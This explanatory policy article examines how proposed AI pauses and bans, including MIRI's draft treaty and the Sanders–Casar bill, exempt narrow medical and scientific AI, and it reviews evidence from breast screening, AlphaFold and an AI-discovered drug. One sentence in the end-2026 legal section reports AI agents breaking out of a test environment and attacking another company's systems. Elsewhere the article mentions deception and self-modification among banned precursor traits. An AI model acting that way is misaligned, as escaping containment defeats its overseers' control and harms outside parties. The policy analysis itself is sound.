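# Exemptions for narrow AI in AI moratoria

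## What an AI moratorium stops and what counts as narrow AI

An AI moratorium, or pause, is a legal halt to developing specified kinds of AI systems. It may last for a fixed time or be open-ended. Proposals usually exempt narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task or serve one domain and can do little outside it, such as software that analyzes chest scans or a model that predicts protein shapes. The exemption, or carve-out, lets medical and scientific uses of AI continue during the moratorium. It is difficult to apply because permitted and forbidden systems depend on much the same chips, methods and engineers.

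Opponents and supporters of a halt both discuss AI's potential medical benefits. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank for technology policy, objected to an American bill against superintelligence, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research. Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI drafted a British bill with the same aim, insists in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the proposal is "not about AI in general". An exemption for narrow AI only partly answers ITIF's objection, which concerned more capable AI of any kind. Some of the gains ITIF hopes for may come from general models, which such an exemption would not cover.

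### Three kinds of moratorium

A pause on training stops developers from making new general models beyond a stated level. The best-known call for one, the March 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Systems already on the market would have stayed there. Because a pause is temporary, its drafters must also decide what ends it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would halt advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

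The same bill permanently bans superintelligence. The term usually means AI that substantially exceeds humans across cognitive tasks, but the bill also includes systems that only match human performance over a broad range of tasks. The ban applies to any system with that level of ability, regardless of who builds it or how. Some supporters want a prohibition that could be lifted, and an October 2025 open letter called for one to last until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Bans on finished systems also tend to extend to the inputs used to build them, because developers can't be sure before a training run what a model will be able to do. The British bill, as described in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), would therefore let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could go into superintelligence.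 Those restrictions could affect developers of protein models, even though such models are far from superintelligence.

A moratorium on data centres halts construction but leaves existing centres running, so developers can keep training models on the chips they have. Its supporters worry about electricity prices and water as much as about AI. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a federal version, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on product safety, jobs and energy costs. A site counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale, or if it exceeds 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The bill makes no exception by use, so a hospital group that wanted a large new cluster for image analysis would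 face the same halt as a chatbot company.

New York's moratorium is different in this respect. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62 of 14 July 2026 pauses discretionary state environmental permits for data centres able to draw 50 megawatts or more, but exempts those "primarily used" for manufacturing, medical care, education or specified research. MeriTalk SLG, a trade publication on state and local government, says the research exemption covers biomedical work, quantum computing, certain university facilities and the Empire AI consortium. Because the exemption requires only that a centre be "primarily" used for these purposes, one that uses most of its capacity for medicine could use the rest for something else.

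"AI moratorium" can also refer to US proposals to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, as in Arnold and Bullock's *The AI Moratorium* (2025). Those proposals would pause regulation rather than AI development.

### Narrow and general-purpose systems

Narrow AI includes chess engines, programs that mark suspicious nodules on lung scans, and AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. None of them can do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter. Narrow systems can still be powerful. Chess engines have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and biologists use AlphaFold's predictions where laboratory measurement would take months.

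A general-purpose model can do a wide range of distinct tasks. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can each write software, translate, summarise case law and answer questions about drug doses, depending on what the user types. A product can therefore have a narrow purpose even though the model inside it can do many other things. For example, a hospital may buy a system solely to write discharge notes, while the underlying model could also write computer viruses.

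How developers make these models explains why. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on an enormous amount of data and has it predict missing pieces. A language model predicts the next fragment of a word, and many protein models predict a hidden amino acid. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the longest and most expensive stage in building a large language model, and the one that gives the model its basic capabilities.

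In post-training, the developer trains the pretrained model further, for example on sample answers written by experts, or by trial and error with a reward for good results. This can turn a raw text predictor into a polite assistant, or a general assistant into one that follows clinical guidelines. Post-training usually builds on the abilities the model already has and rarely removes them. A language model that doctors have tuned on medical records can generally still write code.

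Two units of measurement come up throughout the debate. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the arithmetic that goes into a training run. For a standard language model a good estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

because each unit of data (a fragment of text, or "token") costs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out the corrections. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. FLOP is a total, like the litres of fuel a journey consumes. It gives no information about where the journey went: 10^24 operations on protein sequences and 10^24 operations on web text are the same number.

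An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing hardware based on Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres that can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. A newer chip that works twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. The total FLOP in a training run depends on how many chips it uses, how fast they work and how long it lasts. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of a chip's rated speed, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months, or 8,000 for a year. An inspector who knows how many chips a company owns can therefore work out the largest run it could finish by a given date, but not whether it plans to do one.

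### Three ways to let narrow AI through

The simplest way to exempt narrow AI is to leave it outside the definition of what the law forbids. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly by human-level performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which excludes a scan reader without naming it. A list of permitted uses, like New York's, works in a similar way. Either approach creates a class exemption, which applies automatically to every system that fits the description. The weakness is that developers decide for themselves whether their projects fall outside the ban, and a regulator or court may not review that decision until the model exists.

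Alternatively, drafters can exempt whatever stays under a threshold, which may be an amount of training compute, a number of chips or, for buildings, a number of megawatts. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US House of Representatives, uses a compute threshold, though it regulates developers and does not pause them. It covers only those who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A developer can tell before a training run starts whether it will cross such a threshold. But the threshold does not depend on what the model is for, so a moratorium that used one could stop a very large weather model and exempt a compact general-purpose model.

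Under licensing, an official decides whether each project may proceed. The developer applies, and a reviewer examines the training data, expected abilities and safeguards before granting or refusing a licence. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Case-by-case review can deal with projects that no definition foresaw, but it is slow and needs an agency with enough expert staff. The bill would stop development at once, before the agency exists, so for the first months developers may have nobody to apply to. Drafters can combine licensing with a class exemption for plainly harmless systems, which would shorten the queue.

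### Three test cases

A protein model trained only on biological sequences is about as narrow as a large model can be, in both its data and its abilities, so a definition based on breadth would exempt it. But such a model can use a lot of compute, so a low compute threshold would cover it along with chatbots. A narrow system can also be dangerous, since a tool that helps a chemist design a useful enzyme may help someone else design a toxin. A moratorium meant to keep the public safe might therefore have reason to deny the model an exemption, while one meant only to keep general AI from advancing would not.

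Suppose a company makes a clinical assistant by tuning an existing general language model to take patient histories and suggest diagnoses. A rule based on purpose would class the assistant as medical software. A rule based on ability would class it with the general model, because it can still do most of what that model could. Under a rule based on compute, the classification would depend on whether the regulator counts only the tuning, which may take little compute, or includes the pretraining. If the general model already existed when the pause began, exempting the assistant permits a new use of an old system. But if the company wants to train a better general model next year to improve its diagnoses, the exemption would permit the training run that the pause was meant to stop.

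Some AI systems design AI chips or algorithms. One might arrange the components on a processor, or search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of the work in training. Such a system may be small, unable to use language and harmless to its users, but its output makes the next general model cheaper to train. Measuring the system's breadth or the compute behind it would not show this effect, because it appears in someone else's data centre.

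Policymakers have begun to worry about a related process, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that a reworked FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit duties for it. A California state report, which Al Bayan summarises in Arabic in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, recommends that companies disclose how much computing they devote to automated research and that the authorities be able to restrict it where the risk is catastrophic. These rules suit a frontier model that does the work of a research team, but they fit less well for a modest chip-layout tool that human engineers use, because the tool could lower the cost of training without counting as self-improvement.

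### The law at the end of 2026

No law in force in the United States or the United Kingdom halts the training of AI models or bans superintelligence. Legislators in both countries introduced bills in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment that summer and attacked another company's systems.

The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee in early November. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, and Sanders intends to reintroduce it in the new one, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. His data centre bill, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee in March, would lapse too. The politics have shifted since the summer, with Lau and colleagues putting the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but a ban is still some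 way from having majority support. Any bill would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, and he has resisted much milder oversight. The FRONTIER Act, which House Democrats are reworking, deals mainly with risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

In Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill as a private member's bill, a type that seldom becomes law. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of both Houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date for the bill's second reading and predicted that it would go little further.

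The one binding moratorium is New York's, which governs permits for buildings. The order has no fixed end date and runs until the state finishes an environmental study, though officials have spoken of about a year. It does not affect local permits or applications that were already complete on 14 July. New Mexico may follow. Its governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause new large-scale data centre projects by executive order on her first day, and legislators are discussing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months, to be taken up in the session that opens in January, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

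The heads of the companies now ask for some limits themselves, though short of a pause. In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to give the government power to halt advanced development temporarily and to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has meanwhile voluntarily put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. The delay doesn't cover the company's smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News.

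## How pause proposals treat narrow AI

Most people who call for a pause give narrow AI only a sentence or two. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote treaty articles for it, with numerical limits, an exemption clause and an agency to apply them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would hold back superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

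### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft sorts training runs by size. Below 10^22 FLOP, which it calls the Monitored Threshold, a developer needs no approval and files no report. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer needs approval to train. Above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, the draft forbids training unless an exemption applies.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. The limit is mainly meant to stop developers from substantially improving those models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them openly, so governments could not realistically stop people from running them, but they could stop large modifications.

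These limits are low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the Strict Threshold. The proposal leaves a margin because algorithms improve each year, so the same compute produces more capable models. Ideally, the proposal would limit models by their abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training.

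The thresholds themselves make no exception for narrow systems. A protein model with 3 billion parameters, trained on a trillion amino acids, would need about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which falls just inside the middle band. Its developer would have to report the run in advance and give the coalition's staff access to all the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. Staff could also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities.

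The clinical assistant would face fewer restrictions. A company that tuned an existing 70-billion-parameter language model on a billion tokens of medical text would use about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the Monitored Threshold, and would not have to report it. It would reach the threshold, 10^22 FLOP, at about 24 billion tokens. The same reporting rule would apply to a company tuning the model to write software.

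#### The carve-out clause

The exemption in Article IV(4) allows the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert agency, to authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A carve-out can either allow training runs above the Strict Threshold under the agency's supervision or give runs in the middle band a presumption of approval.

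The clause gives medical developers no right to an exemption, because it says only that the agency "may" grant one. The director-general serves a four-year term but can be removed at any time by an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. Either country can veto the agency's decisions, and the draft does not limit the grounds. China could block an exemption for an American self-driving company for purely commercial reasons, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese maker of medical scanners. Requiring the consent of two rivals may make the exemption hard to abuse, but companies could not count on getting one.

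The presumption of approval binds the technical body, but a separate paragraph requires written approval from the American and Chinese inspectors on site, and the draft does not explain whether the presumption applies to them. Every run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, with no stated exception for exempt projects, so a medical team with a new model design would also need the agency to add its technique to the list. The clause mentions the Strict Threshold but not the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. A hospital consortium that retrained an existing general model on a large archive of records and scans could pass that limit, and would have to argue that the clause's general wording covers it.

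Article II treats any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove what a developer intended. On this wording, a protein laboratory that crossed the Strict Threshold without a carve-out could not defend itself by showing that its model works only on proteins. The exemption applies only if the developer gets authorisation beforehand.

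The draft treaty's definition of AI is broad enough to cover simple software. Scher and colleagues concede that it may be too broad, and they want later drafts to explicitly exclude obviously safe programs, such as spellcheckers and image recognition. This would in effect exempt many scan readers as a class. But they hesitate to narrow the definition much further, because researchers might then switch to a new method that the treaty doesn't cover.

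#### Which research may continue

Article VIII restricts research as well as training, since a better algorithm can improve a model as much as extra chips can. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose systems, methods for training across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. The article exempts narrow work by description rather than by a size limit. Research on specific applications, including medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

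That condition is harder to apply than the list of fields. Suppose a drug-discovery team finds a way to train its protein model on a tenth of the data. The research stays lawful if the method works only on molecules, but if it also works on text, it may become the kind of general improvement that the article restricts, even though the team's purpose has not changed. The team can ask the agency's Research Controls division for a ruling before it starts, but it may not know whether the method works on text until the experiment is over. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring each country to set up secure arrangements for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries.

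Being small does not exempt a system that designs AI chips, because the article names chip design directly. The draft treats this third test case more strictly than a compute limit alone would. The division would class the work as either "Controlled", meaning it can continue under monitoring, or "Banned".

The coalition might also monitor permitted research. It could interview researchers in neighbouring areas, track their employment, and place American and Chinese auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research. For example, a biology institute with a large machine-learning group could keep its exemption and still have foreign auditors on site.

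### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill from Sanders and Casar (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) contains a permanent ban, a temporary pause, and a prohibition on systems with certain dangerous traits. The last of these could affect narrow AI most.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described superintelligence in more than one way. Their one-page summary includes systems that only match human performance and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes only systems that exceed human performance "across most domains". A protein model fits neither description. A general language model that equals professionals in many fields might fit only the first, as might a clinical assistant that its owner could easily turn back into a general one.

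The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports an alternative definition of superintelligence that doesn't depend on breadth. It covers a system able to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No existing medical or scientific system comes close to that ability.

Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the temporary pause covers systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The sponsors' summary gives no figure. If the report is right, the threshold is ten times MIRI's Strict Threshold, and developers of narrow AI could do a good deal of work below it without permission. A protein model above the threshold would have to wait, just as a chatbot would, until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its rules in place. After that, companies would have to submit their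 plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

#### Precursor characteristics

The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Del Schlangen, who criticizes the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill lists six such characteristics and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, including for a company's internal use. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to hack into computers. According to Roll Call, the list also includes the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's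 own functions.

None of these traits requires a system to be general or large. A protein model that made it easier to design a dangerous toxin could fall under the ban on weapons assistance, even if it could do nothing outside biology and took far less than 10^25 operations to train. A tool that finds faster ways to multiply matrices might "greatly accelerate" AI research. Because a narrow purpose would not exempt either system, its developer would have to argue about what the trait means.

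The effect on the clinical assistant could be larger still. Schlangen points out that the sponsors' press release said today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. He argues that, by this account, the bill would outlaw models that laboratories have already built. A court would look at what a particular model does rather than at the press release. But if Schlangen is right, a hospital would lose an assistant built on one of those models, because the bill bans possession and use as well as training. The MIRI draft would let the hospital keep using the assistant.

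Neither the sponsors' summary nor their press release mentions an exemption for narrow, medical or scientific systems. Roll Call reports that Casar told reporters the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". That assurance depends on the bill's definitions, which may well exclude most medical software. But a developer unsure whether the definitions cover its system would have no exemption to invoke, and could face criminal penalties for guessing wrong. According to Reason, these penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations and include prison terms of up to 20 years.

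Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement. Such a bill would probably not cover protein models or clinical assistants, and the disputes would shift to tools for designing chips and algorithms. Its drafters would first have to define recursive self-improvement, which Schlangen says appears once in the current bill, without a definition.

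### The data centre bill

Sanders's data centre bill (S. 4214) contains no exemptions based on use, although its findings quote the 2023 open letter and the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which both concern the most advanced systems.

The halt could apply to a supercomputer that simulates the climate and never runs an AI model, because a large site can count as an AI data centre based on its power supply or cooling alone. The U.S. Senate text treats neighbouring buildings under common ownership as one site, so a university could not avoid the halt by splitting a large cluster between several halls. A site can also count if it is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", but the definition sets no size threshold for this, so a hospital group could not easily tell whether its own servers qualified.

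The conditions for ending the halt make no exception for medicine either. The moratorium lasts until Congress passes a set of laws, one of which must expressly lift it. Until then, a hospital that needed a large new computing cluster would depend on space in existing data centres. The bill also bars exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, whatever the hardware's intended use.

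The bill's lack of an exemption for narrow AI can be defended on the bill's own terms. A data centre for cancer research uses as much power and water as an equally large one for chatbots, so exempting medicine would not help a household worried about its utility bills. The lack of an exemption makes less sense as a response to superintelligence, because a data centre for cancer research is unlikely to produce superintelligence if it is really used as its owner declares.

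### Campaign proposals and the 2023 treaty draft

The March 2023 open letter had less need of an exemption for narrow AI than broader proposals did, because it asked only for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It did not call for a pause on AI development in general, only a step back from the race to ever-larger and less predictable models. It also called for work to make existing systems more accurate and safe, which would leave room for post-training a model like GPT-4 for medical use. However, the GPT-4 threshold is hard to apply to narrow systems. A protein model predicts molecular structures far better than GPT-4 but can't write a sentence, and the letter offers no way to compare the two.

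In November 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft treaty, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its main provision would ban the development of AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of compute. By setting that amount, countries would also limit the size of medical models, perhaps unintentionally.

*A Narrow Path*, published by Miotti's ControlAI in 2024, is a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It combines licensing with bans on particular dangerous abilities, including the ability to improve other AI systems. The bans would not cover a diagnostic tool, which has none of those abilities, but they might cover a tool that designs training algorithms. ControlAI's current British bill is based on similar reasoning and would restrict "precursors".

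PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, asks for a treaty and an international agency that would allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety can be guaranteed. The word "general" effectively exempts narrow systems such as software that reads medical scans, but it leaves unclear whether a general-purpose model sold only to hospitals would still be covered.

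The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* has the narrowest target of all these texts, and its introduction says that innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence but leaves legislators to decide what counts as development. They could cite it in support of a law that bans only the final system, or one that also bans the large training runs leading up to it. The fact that a medical model was very large could bring it under the second law but not the first.

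### Yudkowsky's exception for biology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. In a *TIME* essay that March, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

He then said that, with complete freedom to write the law, he might exempt AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, provided that it was "not trained on text from the internet" and not developed "to the level where they start talking or planning". He added that if the exemption was "remotely complicating the issue", he would drop it at once and shut everything down.

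Yudkowsky's exception requires a system to meet limits on its purpose, training data and ability. A model trained only on protein sequences would qualify, but a clinical assistant whose underlying model learned from internet text would not. Self-driving cars would not qualify either, because they have nothing to do with biology, although MIRI's later draft lists them among its possible carve-outs. The limit on ability matters because a system with an acceptable purpose and training data could still cause harm. Yudkowsky would no longer exempt a biology model if it began to plan.

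The table sets the proposals side by side.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Room for narrow AI | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: draft agreement | Training above 10^24 FLOP, post-training above 10^23, research towards superintelligence | Free below 10^22 FLOP; carve-outs possible even above 10^24 | Technical body, with an American and a Chinese veto |
| Sanders and Casar: superintelligence bill | Superintelligence and precursor traits; advanced AI until rules exist | No exemption in the sponsors' summary; depends on the definitions | New federal department |
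| U.S. Senate: data centre bill | Building and upgrading AI data centres | No exception by use | Congress, through new laws |
| Miotti and Wasil: draft treaty | AI development above a compute cap | Anything below the cap | Countries that agree on the cap |
| 2023 open letter | Training beyond GPT-4 for six months | AI development in general continues | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse |
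| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence for 20 years; certain dangerous abilities | Systems without those abilities, some under licence | Regulators |
| PauseAI | General systems beyond GPT-4 without guaranteed safety | Systems that are not general | International agency |
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Everything else, depending on how legislators define development | Left open |
| Yudkowsky (2023) | All large training runs | Possibly biology-only AI | Left open |

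### Whether to have an exemption at all

Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI among the drawbacks of their own plan, and they call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". Exempting narrow AI reduces both the loss and the restrictions. It also lets officials allow a very large driving model without raising the compute limit for everyone.

Supporters of a pause also have a political reason to exempt narrow AI. Casar's remark about medical breakthroughs and Miotti's similar assurance about his own proposal both answer the fear that a pause would lead to deaths. A government that expects to lose new diagnostic tools has less reason to sign a treaty or obey it. MIRI makes a similar argument about hardware. Its draft lets member countries keep buying and using AI chips under supervision but restricts sales to non-members, so countries benefit from joining. Exempting the training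 of medical AI would add to that benefit.

However, there is little evidence that exemptions win support. New York's moratorium, the one in force, exempts medical care and some research, but the governor imposed it by order and needed no legislative majority. Around 45 local measures on data centres were on American ballots in November 2026, and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to tracking that Landes cites. Those voters cared mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence of their views on medical AI. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar but did not endorse their ban and asked for "a more measured approach". He may have meant something other than a medical exemption.

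Yudkowsky gave up his exception to keep the proposal simple. He thinks a shutdown is so urgent that it matters more than the biology models it would stop, so an exception that slowed agreement would do more harm than good. Negotiators would have to settle what counts as biology, who checks the training data and when a model has begun to plan. A reluctant government could bargain over each question, and its rivals would have reason to suspect that the exemption hides a military or commercial project.

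MIRI partly shares this concern. It defends numerical limits by citing the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, under which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. It argues that a numerical limit avoids disputes about what words mean. Terms such as "medical technology" and "deemed safe" bring those disputes back. To settle them, the draft lets an agency decide and two governments object, which keeps the treaty text short but moves the argument to every individual application.

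If nobody can tell in advance what a large model will be able to do, an official who exempts a medical run above the Strict Threshold can't be sure that the model will have only medical abilities. Supervision during training helps, because staff can test copies of the model and stop the run. Yudkowsky's ban on internet text would also help, by removing the material from which language models learn to write, code and argue. The MIRI clause doesn't include this ban, though the agency could impose it when it grants an exemption. An exemption with both safeguards would be considerably safer than one that relied on the applicant's stated purpose, but it would also exclude any medical product that has to read a doctor's notes.

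The value of an exemption also depends on what else the pause allows. Under the MIRI draft, hospitals could keep using existing models and tune them within the post-training limits, and developers could train new narrow systems up to 10^22 FLOP freely and up to 10^24 with approval. Removing Article IV(4) would take away the easier approval and, above all, the very large new models. That loss might be small in a six-month pause, but over the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind, it could include the most useful medical models anyone would otherwise have built. This makes Yudkowsky's willingness to give up the exception harder to accept for anyone who thinks extinction is much less likely than he does.

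## Medical and biological models: benefits kept and dangers let through

A medical exemption is most valuable if narrow systems already help patients, or soon will, and if general models contribute little to AI's health benefits. The best evidence on narrow systems comes from breast cancer screening, where researchers have tested one in a very large randomised trial.

### Breast screening in Sweden

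Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. The trial used Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as a convolutional neural network, a design suited to images. Its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 mammograms, according to The ASCO Post. The software rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas for radiologists to check. One radiologist read the low- and medium-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones.

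Radiologists in the AI group had 44 per cent less reading to do and found 29 per cent more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0), according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had shown a smaller difference (6.1 compared with 5.1), which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports as not statistically significant. But finding more tumours does not prove that women benefit, because some grow too slowly to cause harm.

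The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The investigators set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 per cent worse and narrowly succeeded, but they did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

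Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), though Gommers and colleagues report this difference only descriptively. The best-supported benefit is that a screening service can do its job at least as well with far fewer hours of radiologists' time. It will take much longer to establish whether screening with AI saves lives.

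Transpara could stay in use during a pause on training. Its makers would need permission only to train a successor, or perhaps to retrain it for a new type of scanner. Under MIRI's draft treaty they probably wouldn't need permission for either, because training image models of this size takes very little compute.

### AlphaFold and rentosertib

Before AlphaFold 2, scientists had determined the structures of about 180,000 proteins. Fortune (2025) reports that biologists now have predicted structures for more than 240 million. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, says that measuring a single structure in the laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more.

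Studies of AlphaFold's effect on research have found mixed results. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded, examined 5 million publications, patents and protein structures. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimentally measured structures at a rate 45 to 49 per cent higher than others in structural biology. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. But Hill and Stein found the total number of structures measured in laboratories had hardly changed. Both findings can be true if the most productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold soonest, and Hill and Stein cite research suggesting they did. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this bias, but their figures still show only associations.

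To get closer to cause and effect, Hill and Stein compared proteins whose structures biologists already knew with those whose structures they didn't, before and after 2021. AlphaFold provided little new information about the first group and a great deal about the second. Basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the solved ones. Early drug testing aimed at those proteins did not rise, at least in the first three years, though companies leave much of that testing unpublished, so the data may not include all of it. There is not yet much evidence that AlphaFold's effect on basic research has changed which drugs doctors can prescribe.

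Rentosertib, an experimental drug from Insilico Medicine, has come further. It is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs that typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. One of Insilico's programs ranked TNIK first among proteins that a drug might act on, although nobody had studied it as a target for this disease. Another program designed molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) says that the work took about 18 months from choosing the target to naming a candidate drug.

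*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. This is encouraging, but these two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and the trial was mainly designed to check safety. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver toxicity or diarrhoea.

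A larger trial will follow 320 patients for a year each. Proffitt (2026) reports in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* that Insilico expects first results in December 2029 and, if all goes well, approval in September 2030. The company picked its target in late 2019, so the whole path would take almost 11 years. AI shortened the first part, but the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after that stage development moves at the same pace as everyone else's.

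A pause that began tomorrow would not delay rentosertib, because the remaining work is recruiting and treating patients. It could delay drugs that nobody has thought of yet, and patients would feel that loss in the late 2030s. Politicians who start a pause might never see the medical harm, and would find it hard to measure.

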